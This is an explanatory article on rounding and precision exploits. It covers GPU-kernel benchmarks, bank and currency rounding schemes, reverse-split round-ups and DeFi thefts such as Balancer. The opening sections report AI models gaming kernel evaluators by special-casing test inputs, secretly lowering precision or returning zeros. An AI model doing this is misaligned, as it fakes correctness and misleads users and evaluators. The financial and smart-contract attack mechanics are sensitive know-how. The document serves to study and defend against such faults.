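The developers also recommend comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion per second, so any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds hasn't done the work. This comparison catches a 283x speedup on softmax but not a 1.741x speedup.

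### Hidden inputs

Testing on a wider range of inputs can expose kernels that work only on the expected numbers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests each kernel on the original inputs and then on three hidden variations, which multiply those inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. A kernel has to pass all four tests.

The negative inputs exposed the most failures. Many tasks use random numbers between 0 and 1 as their standard inputs, including one that applies ReLU, which changes only negative numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for it that returned the input unchanged if the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, for a 374-fold speedup, and ran a proper ReLU otherwise. A test that changed only the dimensions would therefore have missed the shortcut.

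Changing the scale exposed numerical faults. In another task, GPT-5.5's kernel calculated the variance, a measure of how spread out numbers are, as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, and it's fast because the program reads the numbers only once. But it can subtract two large, nearly equal numbers. For 4,096 and 4,098, the average of the squares is 16,785,410 and the square of the average is 16,785,409, so the variance is 1. The 32-bit format can store only even numbers at that size, so it rounds the second figure to 16,785,408 and the program gets a variance of 2.

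The kernel's errors were below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but the largest error was 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, and 0.089 when they multiplied them by 0.01. The slower method avoids the problem by finding the average first and then measuring each number's distance from it.

Some faulty kernels still passed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for a task that averages about a billion values, each calculated with a random +1 or −1 from a list. The kernel used the wrong entry from the list for nearly every value. Because the entries were random, the average hardly changed and stayed within the tolerance on all four sets of inputs.

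Another survivor relied on underflow. The task was to multiply 32,768 numbers and record every intermediate product. With random numbers between 0 and 1, the product underflows to zero within about 150 steps. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped multiplying once the product reached zero, which gave a 4.3x speedup. Zhang and colleagues classified this as an exploit, as did the two language models they used to review the code. But multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero, so stopping early changes the result only if a later input is infinity or NaN. The shortcut is a valid optimization for ordinary inputs, though it helps most on the benchmark's data.

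In three other tasks, unlike softmax, zero was the exact answer for every input. One was to subtract the average from a set of numbers and then average the result. GPT-5.5 recognized this in all three tasks and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 34 to 235 times. Testing on hidden inputs could not expose the shortcut because the zeros were always correct, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

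### Choosing a tolerance and a reference

A stricter tolerance would catch more errors but also reject more correct kernels. Zhang and colleagues use 0.001 for 32-bit tasks because they estimate that legitimate rounding can produce errors of about 0.0006 after several large sums. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 reduced the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 for the same kernels. The researchers explain that the stricter test mostly removed tasks with large sums, on which the model's kernels were slow. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83% of the same tasks with either tolerance.

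A more accurate reference makes a tight tolerance easier to justify. Suppose the reference is 0.0003 too high and the new kernel is 0.0003 too low. The evaluator counts the full 0.0006 difference as the kernel's error. If the reference is almost exact, the evaluator measures an error of only about 0.0003.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, calculates the reference in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds it once, to the format under test. Sarkar also varies input sizes and sets a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. In a test on 24 kernels, this method caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones, while a conventional check at one fixed size passed the faulty kernels too.

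One of the faulty kernels gave wrong results only for some row lengths. It calculated softmax in blocks and filled unused places at the end of a block with 0 instead of minus infinity. Softmax takes the exponential of each number, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the unused places received a share of the total. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, each zero gets 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the error disappears. Sarkar's method detected the error in 13 of 30 random tests.

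Sarkar planted all nine faults, basing them on mistakes that other researchers had seen language models make, so the result shows which mistakes a loose check can miss but not how often models make them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the input sizes fixed because programmers often make a kernel faster by designing it for one size. Whether failure at another size counts as a fault depends on what the user asked for.

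In a companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), Sarkar sets tolerances from the errors that correct kernels make. Across 8,076 test results, these tolerances detected faulty kernels 229 more times than the hand-picked ones did. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) objects that tighter tolerances also reject some correct kernels and proposes a measure of correctness that doesn't use a tolerance.

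### When lower precision is cheating

Using fewer digits is a common way to speed up a kernel. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, 2026) describes a benchmark of 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. The researchers had AI agents write and improve kernels for these tasks, and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploiting the evaluator. The most common exploit was reduced precision, found in 259 submissions (6.4% of the total). These kernels typically calculated in 16 bits when the task called for 32, then converted the results back to 32. Most of the other rejected kernels interfered with the timing or reused earlier results. A language model did some of the screening by reading the code, so the counts depend partly on how it classified the code.

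Converting a number back to 32 bits restores its format but not its lost digits. Just above 1, the 16-bit format can store only numbers about 0.001 apart, so it rounds 1.0004 to 1. The result is still 1 after conversion to 32 bits, an error of 0.0004. If atol and rtol are both 0.0001, the evaluator accepts errors up to about 0.0002 here and rejects the result. If both are 0.001, it accepts errors up to about 0.002, and the result passes. The looser tolerance that Zhang and colleagues chose to protect legitimate sums can therefore also let through some 16-bit arithmetic.

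The case for allowing lower precision is that AI developers use it all the time. Neural networks often work well with fewer digits, and chipmakers build hardware for it. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a mode called TF32, which takes 32-bit numbers but rounds them to about the precision of the 16-bit format before multiplying. PyTorch programmers can turn it on with one line of code. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible when running neural networks. On this view, not using TF32 wastes expensive hardware.

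The argument against allowing TF32 is that someone who asks for a 32-bit calculation may need the digits it drops, and can't tell from the format of the result that they are missing. TF32 also makes the comparison unfair if the reference calculates in full 32-bit precision, because part of the speedup comes from the hardware mode, and the model gets credit for changing a setting.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by turning on TF32 for the reference too. With this change and the hidden inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models they tested beat PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, the TF32 change alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. When they instead asked for bfloat16 kernels and ran the reference in bfloat16 too, its speedup on the same tasks was 1.63, mainly because it combined steps to avoid moving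 data in and out of memory.

Lin and colleagues accept that some 32-bit tasks don't need all 32 bits. They allow a kernel to use lower precision internally if its input and output formats match and its results meet a tight tolerance. To set the tolerance for most tasks, they run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find how much error they must allow, and add 25%. Their evaluator also rejects an output of zeros unless the correct output is trivial.

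Wafer's *Introducing KernelArena* describes a stricter benchmark for 4-bit kernels, in which the task specifies the low-precision format and the output must match the reference bit for bit. Exact matching is more practical for 4-bit numbers because they have only 16 possible patterns, so rounding the final result removes many small differences.

| Benchmark | How it treats lower precision |
|---|---|
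| KernelBench | Accepts it within 0.0001 for 32-bit tasks and 0.01 for 16-bit tasks |
| KernelBench-Verified | Accepts it within 0.001 for 32-bit tasks, but also gives the reference TF32 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Allows it if the formats match and the result meets a calibrated tolerance; 33 tasks specify 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic |
| KernelArena's 4-bit tasks | Specify the low-precision format and require an exact match |

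These rules make the same kernel acceptable in one benchmark and an exploit in another. Lin and colleagues' figure of 6.4% therefore measures violations of their rules, and some of the kernels that broke them might have been adequate for users who needed fewer digits.

### Testing inside a real application

Running a kernel in the system that will use it can show whether the lost digits matter. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from changes programmers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. It puts each new kernel into the original software, runs the usual tests of the kernel, and then measures the whole system's speed and the accuracy of the AI model running on it.

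On average, the five AI models tested wrote kernels that passed all the usual tests in 43% of tasks, but only 19% of attempts also preserved accuracy and speed. Of the kernels that passed, 48% preserved the AI model's accuracy. These averages come from small samples, since no model passed the usual tests on more than 15 tasks.

In one case, a kernel with tiny errors passed every test of the kernel itself but lowered a language model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The kernel split a long sum among parallel workers and added their results in whatever order they finished, so its output could change slightly from one run to the next. It also rounded directly to the output format, while the original always rounded to bfloat16 first. The language model used the kernel in dozens of layers and ran those layers again for every token it generated, so the differences built up over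 thousands of steps.

The new kernel's results differed consistently from the original's, which was a problem even though the new kernel wasn't necessarily less precise. If the output format had more digits than bfloat16, skipping the extra rounding could make a single result more accurate.

Huang and colleagues argue that no tolerance for a single kernel can reliably catch a hidden reduction in precision, because the acceptable error depends on where the kernel is used. A model with more layers uses the kernel more often, and errors can build up over more steps in a longer answer. Testing the whole system also makes it harder to benefit from hiding the reduction, since the resulting errors can lower the model's accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, the lower precision may be reasonable for that application, but the kernel would need another test before being used in a different one.

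## Rounding rules in banks, currency conversion and share splits

Every financial ledger has a smallest unit, such as a cent or a whole share, and a rule for handling any fraction of that unit. If interest on an account comes to $10.004, the bank pays $10.00 and keeps four tenths of a cent. If it comes to $10.006, the bank pays $10.01 and the customer gains the same amount.

Rounding to the nearest unit changes an amount by at most half a unit. Suppose the unit is u, each transaction costs the customer c in fees and other expenses, and the customer can make N transactions. The most that the customer can gain is

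N × (u/2 − c).

If the unit is one cent and each transaction costs 0.2 cents, the profit is at most 0.3 cents per transaction, or $3,000 for a million transactions. If the cost is half a cent or more, repeating the transaction never makes a profit. A rule that always rounds in the customer's favor raises the maximum rounding gain to almost a whole cent, before costs. Under either rule, a bank can remove the profit with a small fee or keep it trivial by limiting the number of transactions.

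### The Vancouver Stock Exchange index

Small remainders can add up even when nobody is trying to collect them. The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a share index at 1,000 points in January 1982. By late November 1983 the index had fallen to 524.811, but its correct value was 1,098.892.

The *Toronto Star*, quoted by the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985), explained that the Vancouver Stock Exchange calculated its index to four decimal places but kept only three, dropping the last digit instead of rounding. A value of 800.1239 would have become 800.123. According to WordDisk's *Vancouver Stock Exchange*, each calculation started from the shortened result of the one before, so the losses accumulated.

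Floyd checked whether such small errors could explain such a large loss. If the last digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, dropping it loses 0.00045 points on average. The newspaper reported that the index lost about a point a day, which would take roughly 2,000 updates, and that it often changed as many as 3,000 times a day. The total loss of 574 points would take about 1.3 million updates.

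Rounding to the nearest thousandth would have removed most of the error, but rounding ties up would still have left the index too high. About one value in ten would have been a tie, so this rule would have added 0.00005 points per update on average, or about 64 points after 1.3 million updates. Rounding ties to the even neighbour would have avoided this drift.

There is no evidence that anyone exploited the error. Consultants eventually corrected it, and the index more than doubled over a weekend.

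### Salami slicing

A bank that drops fractions of a cent has real money left over, unlike the Vancouver case, where the missing points went to nobody. Salami slicing means stealing tiny amounts from a huge number of accounts. In the classic story, a bank programmer changes the interest calculation to round every payment down and send the fractions to the programmer's own account.

People have repeated this story for decades, with little evidence. Snopes' *The Salami Technique* recounts a version in which a company promotion accidentally exposes the thief, and presents it as a legend. In the online post *Computer programmer steals insignificant interest on savings?*, Churchill (1993) recalled hearing that a programmer at the Bank of Hawaii had collected about $40,000 a month this way. Churchill believed it until a business school instructor told much the same story with different details.

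The Hawaii figure is hard to reconcile with monthly interest payments. Dropping fractions of a cent yields about half a cent per payment, so $40,000 a month would take 8 million payments, and Hawaii had only about 1.1 million people. The sum is possible with about 270,000 accounts if the bank rounded interest every day, but the story doesn't mention daily rounding.

*The first salami attack?*, a 2007 post on Adam Shostack's blog, asked readers for the first documented theft or attempted theft of this kind. It later added one lead, Thomas Whiteside's 1978 book *Computer Capers*, which was based mostly on articles in the *New Yorker*, but gave no name, bank or date from the book. The rounding version of salami slicing is technically plausible, but these accounts don't establish that it happened.

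The programmer in the story also doesn't need to find a fault, because an insider who can edit the code can create one. Because the fractions stay inside the bank, its books would still balance, and reconciliation (checking that separate records agree) could miss the theft. An auditor would be more likely to notice that one account had received millions of tiny credits.

### Converting to euros without a fee

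An outsider can't change the rounding rule but may be able to choose the amounts. With ordinary amounts, rounding to the nearest unit is close to neutral. In *Coins study*, Horst used about 70,000 sales receipts to examine the effect of rounding each final shop total to the nearest 5 euro cents, and expected virtually no change in the price level. Some totals round up, others round down, and few shoppers plan their purchases around the last digit.

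*Asymmetric Currency Rounding* (M'Raïhi, Naccache and Tunstall, 2000) examined what could happen if people chose the amounts they converted. The euro began in January 1999, but people went on using national currencies until 2002. European rules forbade fees for converting national currencies into euros, because fees might have discouraged people from adopting the new currency. This removed the cost that normally makes tiny conversions unprofitable.

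Illinois Wesleyan University's *The days previous to the currency switch*, for example, gives the official rate of 166.386 Spanish pesetas to the euro and the rule of rounding to the nearest cent, with half a cent rounded up. The table applies this rate and rule to the smallest amounts.

| Pesetas converted | Exact value in euro cents | Cents received | Customer's gain or loss in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
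| 1 | 0.601 | 1 | +0.399 |
| 2 | 1.202 | 1 | −0.202 |
| 3 | 1.803 | 2 | +0.197 |
| 4 | 2.404 | 2 | −0.404 |
| 5 | 3.005 | 3 | −0.005 |

The five results almost cancel, with a total loss of 0.015 cents. A tester who averaged the results for a range of amounts would conclude that the rule was fair. But a customer who always converted one peseta would gain 0.399 cents every time. A million of these conversions would turn a million pesetas, worth €6,010, into €10,000.

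At a bank counter, each conversion would have taken time worth far more than the gain, so exploiting the rounding depended on automatic payments. A fee of 0.4 cents would have made one-peseta conversions unprofitable, but a customer could have switched to converting 99 pesetas, worth 59.5002 cents, and gained almost half a cent each time. It would have taken a fee of half a cent to remove the profit for every amount, and the rules did not allow one.

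The rules did prevent a different rounding error. HCL Software's *Euro currency guidelines* explains that programs had to divide by the official rate and could not multiply by its inverse, because doing so loses precision. Dividing a billion pesetas by 166.386 gives €6,010,121.04, but multiplying by the inverse rounded to six significant figures, 0.00601012, gives €6,010,120.00. Programs still had to round the result of the division to a cent.

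M'Raïhi and colleagues proposed using cryptography so that neither party could predict who would gain from the rounding. A simple version would round 0.601 cents up to 1 cent with a probability of 60.1% and down to zero otherwise. The customer would receive 0.601 cents on average, so there would be no advantage in choosing a particular amount.

The paper analyzes a possible fraud rather than an actual theft. The opportunity ended when the euro replaced the national currencies.

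### Research on internet banking

Online banking created a similar opportunity by making very small conversions quick and cheap. ACROS Security (2012), which reviews banks' systems, reported that it regularly found rounding flaws in currency exchange. It traced the idea to the euro paper and to a 2008 paper from the security company Corsaire.

In ACROS's example, 100 euros normally cost about 130 dollars, so one US cent is worth 0.77 euro cents, which rounds up to 1. A customer who converts one cent at a time gains 0.23 euro cents per conversion. Exchanging $100 this way would take 10,000 conversions and yield €100, about €23 more than at the normal rate.

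Kolsek (2012), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Is Your Online Bank Vulnerable To Currency Rounding Attacks?* that the technique seemed to be perfectly legal and could make tens of thousands of euros or dollars a day. The legal claim is a security company's opinion, not a court ruling. Even at the maximum of half a cent per conversion, making €10,000 a day would take 2 million conversions, or about 23 every second, and few customers could send requests that fast without the bank noticing.

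Adrian Furtunã, a security tester at KPMG Romania, demonstrated a slower version after an online bank hired him to look for ways to breach its systems, according to Geeks are Sexy's *Rounding error robot no multi-million dollar operation* (2013). He noticed that account balances had two decimal places while exchange rates had more, so the bank had to round each conversion.

The presentation *Practical exploitation of rounding vulnerabilities in internet banking applications* (Furtunã, 2013) covers automating a Digipass, a handheld device that generates codes for approving bank transactions. Furtunã built a machine to operate the device. Vice reported that he tested it only in a laboratory, never on a live banking system, and that it could have made around €2,000 a month. If rounding gained at most half a cent per currency conversion, that would take at least 400,000 conversions a month, or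 one every six and a half seconds, day and night.

Furtunã suggested that a bank could limit how many transactions a customer makes in a given period, charge a small fee for currency exchange, or set a minimum amount. It could also monitor accounts for unusually large numbers of small transactions and forbid the practice.

The fee raises c and the limit caps N, so both act directly on the profit condition. A minimum amount works less directly, because rounding can still yield up to half a cent on a large conversion. But banks usually buy a currency at one rate and sell it at another, and the customer's loss from this difference grows with the amount. If the difference costs the customer 1%, the loss is 0.01 cents on a one-cent conversion and a full cent on a one-euro conversion, which is twice the largest possible gain from rounding.

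### Reverse share splits

When the smallest unit is a whole share, rounding can be worth several dollars. Companies often use a reverse split to raise a low share price, because stock exchanges such as Nasdaq remove companies whose shares stay below a minimum price. In a 1-for-20 reverse split, every 20 old shares become one new share worth about 20 times as much. Someone with 30 old shares is owed one and a half new ones, and the company can either pay cash for the half or round it up to a whole share.

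Rounding up was meant to protect existing shareholders, but it gives the largest bonus to someone who holds a single share. If the old shares trade at $0.50, a person who buys one before a 1-for-20 reverse split receives a new share worth about $10 and gains about $9.50. If the company rounds up each account separately, 100 accounts with one share each would gain about $950, while one account with 100 shares would gain nothing, because 100 divides evenly by 20. Trading costs hardly matter at this scale, so the main limit is the number of accounts.

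Companies have to announce their reverse splits in advance, so investors did not need to search for a hidden fault. SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers and investment banks, sent the exchanges a letter, *Reverse Stock Splits and Fractional Share Round-Ups* (2025), describing how the method spread through social media and online message boards. Some of these also tracked how different brokers were responding. In July 2022 the programmer NelsonDane started *auto-rsa* (2022), a public project for automating these trades.

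The best-documented case involves Upexi, a US consumer products company that announced a 1-for-20 reverse split on 27 September 2024. *Friction of fractions*, a case study by the shareholder record-keeper Computershare, reports that about 195,000 new shareholders appeared over the next four trading days, increasing the number of individual shareholders 40-fold. Each bought a single share, and the purchases were microseconds apart, far too fast for people placing orders by hand.

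The 195,000 new investors had bought about 0.9% of the company. Rounding up their holdings and those of other investors required 202,183 additional shares, when the company had only 1,040,886 after the split. If each new investor received a whole share, together they would own about 16% of the company, at the expense of the other shareholders.

Upexi sued in federal court in Nevada in November 2024, alleging market manipulation and seeking to identify the traders. Computershare describes wash trading and matched orders, in which cooperating parties trade with themselves or one another, and says the shares went to accounts chosen in advance. These are allegations, and public reports do not establish who was responsible or what software they used.

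The traders may not have kept the gain. In a filing covering the period to September 2025, Upexi reported that it issued the additional shares on 23 October 2024 and learned a week later that they had been returned to the firm that keeps its shareholder records. Upexi still described the possible dilution as a risk and the lawsuit as a way to eliminate it.

Other companies refused to deliver the extra shares or changed their terms after the announcement. SIFMA explained that this could leave brokers with a loss. A broker might show the rounded-up share in a customer's account before the company delivered it, and the customer might sell it immediately. If the company then paid cash for the fraction instead, the broker would have to buy a whole share at the new price, and the cash would probably not cover the purchase.

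In a March 2025 letter, SIFMA asked the exchanges to consider banning such changes and making cash the standard treatment, citing a 191% rise in reverse splits seen by its members from 2023 to 2024. A footnote in the letter gives a much smaller increase for Nasdaq, from 373 alerts to 396, or about 6%. The 191% figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast the problem grew, though the Upexi case shows how large the problem could be in a single split.

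One possible fix is to round once per broker instead of once per customer. A broker with 10,000 customers would then receive at most one extra share, however many accounts those customers opened. But shareholders listed directly in the company's records might still have their fractions rounded up, while those who hold shares through a broker would not. Computershare warns that this unequal treatment could lead to lawsuits.

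In December 2025, SIFMA's *Reverse Stock Splits and Fractional Share Management* (2025) recommended cash as the default for everyone. For companies that still round up, it suggested capping the total number of extra shares or the value each shareholder can receive. The advice is voluntary. Nasdaq has separately restricted repeated reverse splits, and Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) describes a threshold of a combined ratio of 250-to-1 or more over two years. Nasdaq's restriction addresses how often companies combine their shares but doesn't cover what they do with fractions.

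Paying cash removes the bonus because the payment is proportional to the holding. In the earlier example, the owner of one old share would receive a twentieth of a $10 share's value, or $0.50, which is what the old share cost. Splitting a holding among 100 accounts would gain only what the final rounding to a cent allowed. Computershare notes that the company doesn't have to use its own money, because it can combine the fractions into whole shares, sell them on the market and divide the proceeds.

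## Rounding direction in cryptocurrency exchanges

A bank customer who exploits rounding gains a fraction of a cent at a time. A rounding error in a cryptocurrency exchange can be far more profitable if it changes the exchange's prices, because the gain then grows with the size of the trade. On 3 November 2025, an attacker used such errors to take more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer, although each was worth less than a trillionth of a cent.

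### How a pool sets prices

People on a decentralized exchange such as Balancer trade with a pool, whereas people on a stock exchange trade with each other. A pool is a smart contract that holds two or more kinds of cryptocurrency token. Depositors supply the tokens and receive pool tokens in return. Pool tokens work like shares in a fund, so someone who owns 1% of them can withdraw 1% of the pool's assets.

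The contract calculates its prices from its balances. One of the simplest rules is that a trade must not reduce the product of the two balances. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 of token A and 1,000 of token B, so the product is 1,000,000. A trader pays in 100 A, which brings that balance to 1,100. The pool must keep at least 1,000,000 / 1,100 ≈ 909.09 B, so it can pay out about 90.91 B, ignoring fees. The next 100 A would buy fewer B, because the pool now holds more A and less B.

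Smart contracts normally use whole numbers, because thousands of computers run the same contract and have to agree on every digit of the result, and Solidity has no floating-point numbers. The contract therefore can't pay out 90.91 B. If it pays 90 B, the product rises to 1,001,000 and the depositors gain slightly, but if it pays 91 B, the product falls to 999,900 and they lose. For this reason, contracts usually round down what a customer receives and round up what they pay.

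One ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, contains 10^18 of these units, so each is worth less than a trillionth of a cent. Collecting remainders, as in the currency conversion schemes, would be pointless. Even a trader who gained a whole unit on each of a trillion trades would make less than a cent, and would pay a network fee on every transaction.

### Why small balances are dangerous

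The importance of a one-unit error depends on the size of the balance.

| Balance, in smallest units | One-unit error as a share of the balance |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 9 | 11% |

Since the contract uses its balances to calculate prices, an 11% error in a balance can cause a large error in a price.

Exchange rates are one source of rounding errors. Suppose one unit of token A is always worth 1.1 units of token B. To compare its balances of the two tokens, an exchange's contract multiplies the amount of A by 1.1 and drops any fraction. For 1,000,000,009 units, the exact result is 1,100,000,009.9, and dropping the fraction loses less than one part in a billion. For 9 units, the exact result is 9.9 and the contract records 9. The loss is again 0.9, but it is now about 9% of the value, and the contract is treating the two tokens as equally valuable.

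Pools normally hold far more than a billion units, so tests with realistic amounts show only negligible rounding errors. But trades change a pool's balances, and a customer who takes out almost everything can reduce a balance to a handful of units. At nine units, the relative error is more than 100 million times larger than at a billion.

### The Balancer theft

The attacker targeted Balancer's Composable Stable Pools, which are designed for assets that trade at a nearly fixed rate, such as ether and tokens that represent ether held elsewhere. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) explains that the contract estimated the total value of a pool, called D, and that the price of a pool token was roughly D divided by the number of pool tokens. Anything that lowered this estimate therefore made pool tokens cheaper.

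The contract converted every amount to a common scale, did its calculations, and converted the results back. It always rounded down when converting to the common scale, but when converting back it rounded in whichever direction protected the pool. Rounding down first was a mistake when a customer asked to receive a particular amount and the contract had to work out the payment, because it charged for the rounded amount but handed over the full one. In the example above, it would hand over tokens worth 9.9 and charge for 9.

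The rounding difference would have been worthless at ordinary balances. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing company OpenZeppelin, explain that the attacker first reduced the pools' balances to very low levels. This would normally require an enormous amount of money, but Balancer let customers combine many trades into a batch and settle only the net amount at the end. The attacker could therefore effectively borrow pool tokens to trade within the batch.

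The profit came from something like short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Suppose someone borrows 1,000,000 pool tokens and exchanges them for assets at a price of 1. If the price falls to 0.60, buying the pool tokens back costs 600,000, which leaves a profit of 400,000 at the other depositors' expense. Ten successive falls of 5% would lower the price that far.

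Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) estimate in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that rounding could cause an error of up to 10% in a single operation at these tiny balances. The attacker combined dozens of small trades so that the errors compounded. One transaction took about $63 million from two pools, or at least hundreds of thousands of dollars per trade on average. A blockchain carries out a transaction completely or not at all, so nobody could intervene between trades.

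Balancer used the same faulty code for all its pools of this type, and other exchanges had copied it. BlockSec reports that other people repeated the attack on several blockchains within minutes of the first exploit becoming public.

### What the auditors had reviewed

Balancer's developers acknowledged in a code comment that the program rounded every amount in the same direction, "as the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". Brener and colleagues found that the developers had also written, in an earlier version of the comment, that there was no rounding error unless someone replaced the function that supplied the scaling factors.

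In the original pools, the scaling factors only adjusted for the number of decimal places each token used. Multiplying by a power of ten is exact, so there was nothing to round. On 16 July 2021 the developers introduced a type of pool whose scaling factors also included exchange rates, and in September they made the same change in the pools that the attacker would empty four years later. The rounding code had not changed, but it was no longer harmless because multiplying by the new factors could now require rounding.

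According to Brener and colleagues, four independent companies audited parts of Balancer's code. OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits were two of them. The table combines OpenZeppelin's account with Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*.

| Audit | What it covered | What happened with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | The original stable and weighted pools | Scaling was still exact |
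| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | An early version of the system | The fault did not exist yet, but the auditors found similar rounding errors |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the original stable pools | Balancer added new types of pool during and after the audit, outside its scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools, one of the new types | The auditors reported the fault but could not determine its severity |
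| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The Composable Stable Pools | The audit excluded the library that contained the pools' formulas |

In October 2021, Trail of Bits couldn't tell whether anyone could profit from the fault in the linear pools as Balancer had configured them, and it recommended much more testing of rounding directions. Trail of Bits now says the attacker used the same vulnerability in a different type of pool.

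Both companies are describing their own work, and both have a reason to emphasize what they were not hired to check. But the audits' dates and scopes support their main point that no audit in the table covered the whole combination of new scaling factors, old rounding code and nearly empty pools. Trail of Bits also admits that its standards were looser in 2021. It rated the arithmetic in the linear pools "Moderate", but would now rate any code without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak".

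Security companies disagree about whether the usual rounding rule is enough. BlockSec concluded from the theft that every operation should round in the pool's favour. Trail of Bits considers this rule insufficient when a customer can combine several operations, and advises developers to write down and test more detailed invariants.

The rule can be hard to apply to a pool's estimated value. Rounding the estimate down protects the pool when a customer cashes in pool tokens, because the customer receives less, but harms it when a customer buys pool tokens, because the customer pays too little. A programmer who rounds the estimate once and uses it for both purposes will favour the customer in one of them, and a batch of trades can include both.

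### Losses and recoveries

Most estimates of the loss are between $120 million and $128 million. Brener and colleagues estimate more than $120 million and BlockSec more than $125 million, both including losses at exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. Barda and colleagues give $128.64 million. The security company Cyvers estimated about $128 million on the day of the theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025).

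Sources also differ on how many blockchains were affected. Barda and colleagues count six, and Trail of Bits counts nine. Verichains' *Balancer Exploit* names nine: Ethereum, Base, Avalanche, Gnosis, Berachain, Polygon, Sonic, Arbitrum and Optimism.

Some of the disagreement may be about whether to subtract money that other people rescued. SecurityWeek reported that a quick response had reduced the initial estimate of $128 million by more than $20 million. By February 2026, BlockSec put reported recoveries at about $45 million.

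The early recoveries came mainly from StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, and Berachain. AMBCrypto reported that StakeWise had recovered $20 million and Berachain $12.8 million. StakeWise used emergency powers over its own token. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Berachain changed its blockchain's software to undo the damage and that Polygon's operators refused to process the attacker's transactions.

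Sonic was less successful when it froze an account holding about $3 million in tokens from Beets, an exchange that used Balancer's code. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), also at OpenZeppelin, explain that the freeze stopped the account from paying transaction fees. But the tokens accepted signed permissions, so the attacker authorized a second account to move the tokens, then exchanged them for other assets.

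These measures required people who could override the normal rules of a token or blockchain. Balancer had given up some of that power. SecurityWeek noted that the theft mainly affected older pools that Balancer could no longer pause.

AMBCrypto also reported that the total value of deposits in Balancer fell from $443 million to $186 million, and called the $257 million difference a loss. The drop is about twice the highest estimate of the theft, so roughly half of it must have had another cause, probably withdrawals by depositors.

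### KyberSwap and yETH

KyberSwap lost about $48 million in a similar way in November 2023, before the Balancer theft. The exchange let depositors offer their tokens within a chosen price range. Whenever the price crossed the edge of a range, the contract had to add those tokens to its calculations or remove them. Security analysts traced the theft to a rounding error near one of these edges. One calculation indicated that the price had not reached the edge, although the contract's stored price had already passed it. The contract then counted the same tokens twice and offered prices suitable for a much larger pool. The size of the rounding error hardly mattered, because the error changed whether the contract registered the crossing.

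In late November 2025, an attacker exploited rounding to steal from Yearn's yETH pool. The pool used repeated calculations to decide how many pool tokens to issue, and one quantity in its formula depended on the product of its balances. According to Vora and colleagues, the attacker made the balances so uneven that repeated rounding down reduced this quantity to zero, which removed it from the calculation.

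A simpler calculation shows how repeated rounding down can produce a zero. Suppose a program starts with 5, multiplies by 0.3 in each round and drops the fraction. The first result is 1.5, which it stores as 1. The second is 0.3, which it stores as 0, and every later result is also 0. In the yETH pool, the zero removed a limit on how many pool tokens the contract could issue, so it issued far too many. As in the Cetus theft, the attacker got an artificially large claim on real assets.

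The yETH theft also involved integer wraparound. The attacker reduced the number of pool tokens to zero, which made the contract run code intended only for a new pool. A subtraction in that code went below zero and wrapped around to a very large number, and the contract created about 2 × 10^56 pool tokens. The attacker used them to take the remaining assets from a separate pool that traded yETH.

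Trail of Bits describes a broader rise in rounding thefts. In 2021 the largest cryptocurrency thefts came from stolen passwords and keys or from mistakes in controlling who could use a function, and the industry did not consider rounding a major risk. In 2023 a rounding fault emptied the lending service Hundred Finance. Attackers then used the same fault against several other services, including Sonne Finance in one of the largest thefts of 2024.

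### The evidence for automated search

The Balancer attacker almost certainly used a program to choose the trades. BlockSec reports that the attacker combined calculations outside the blockchain with simulations on it, and adjusted each trade to the pool's current balances, exchange rates, fees and other settings. The attacker also created a smart contract to help with these calculations. In this sense the attacker was an optimizer, searching for the most profitable version of a known exploit.

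The auditors' accounts don't explain how the attacker found the fault. The attacker could have used an automated search, or read the comment in the public code or Trail of Bits' 2021 report. Trail of Bits had found similar faults that year with a fuzzer, a program that tests code on large numbers of generated inputs, so automated tools could already find faults of this kind.

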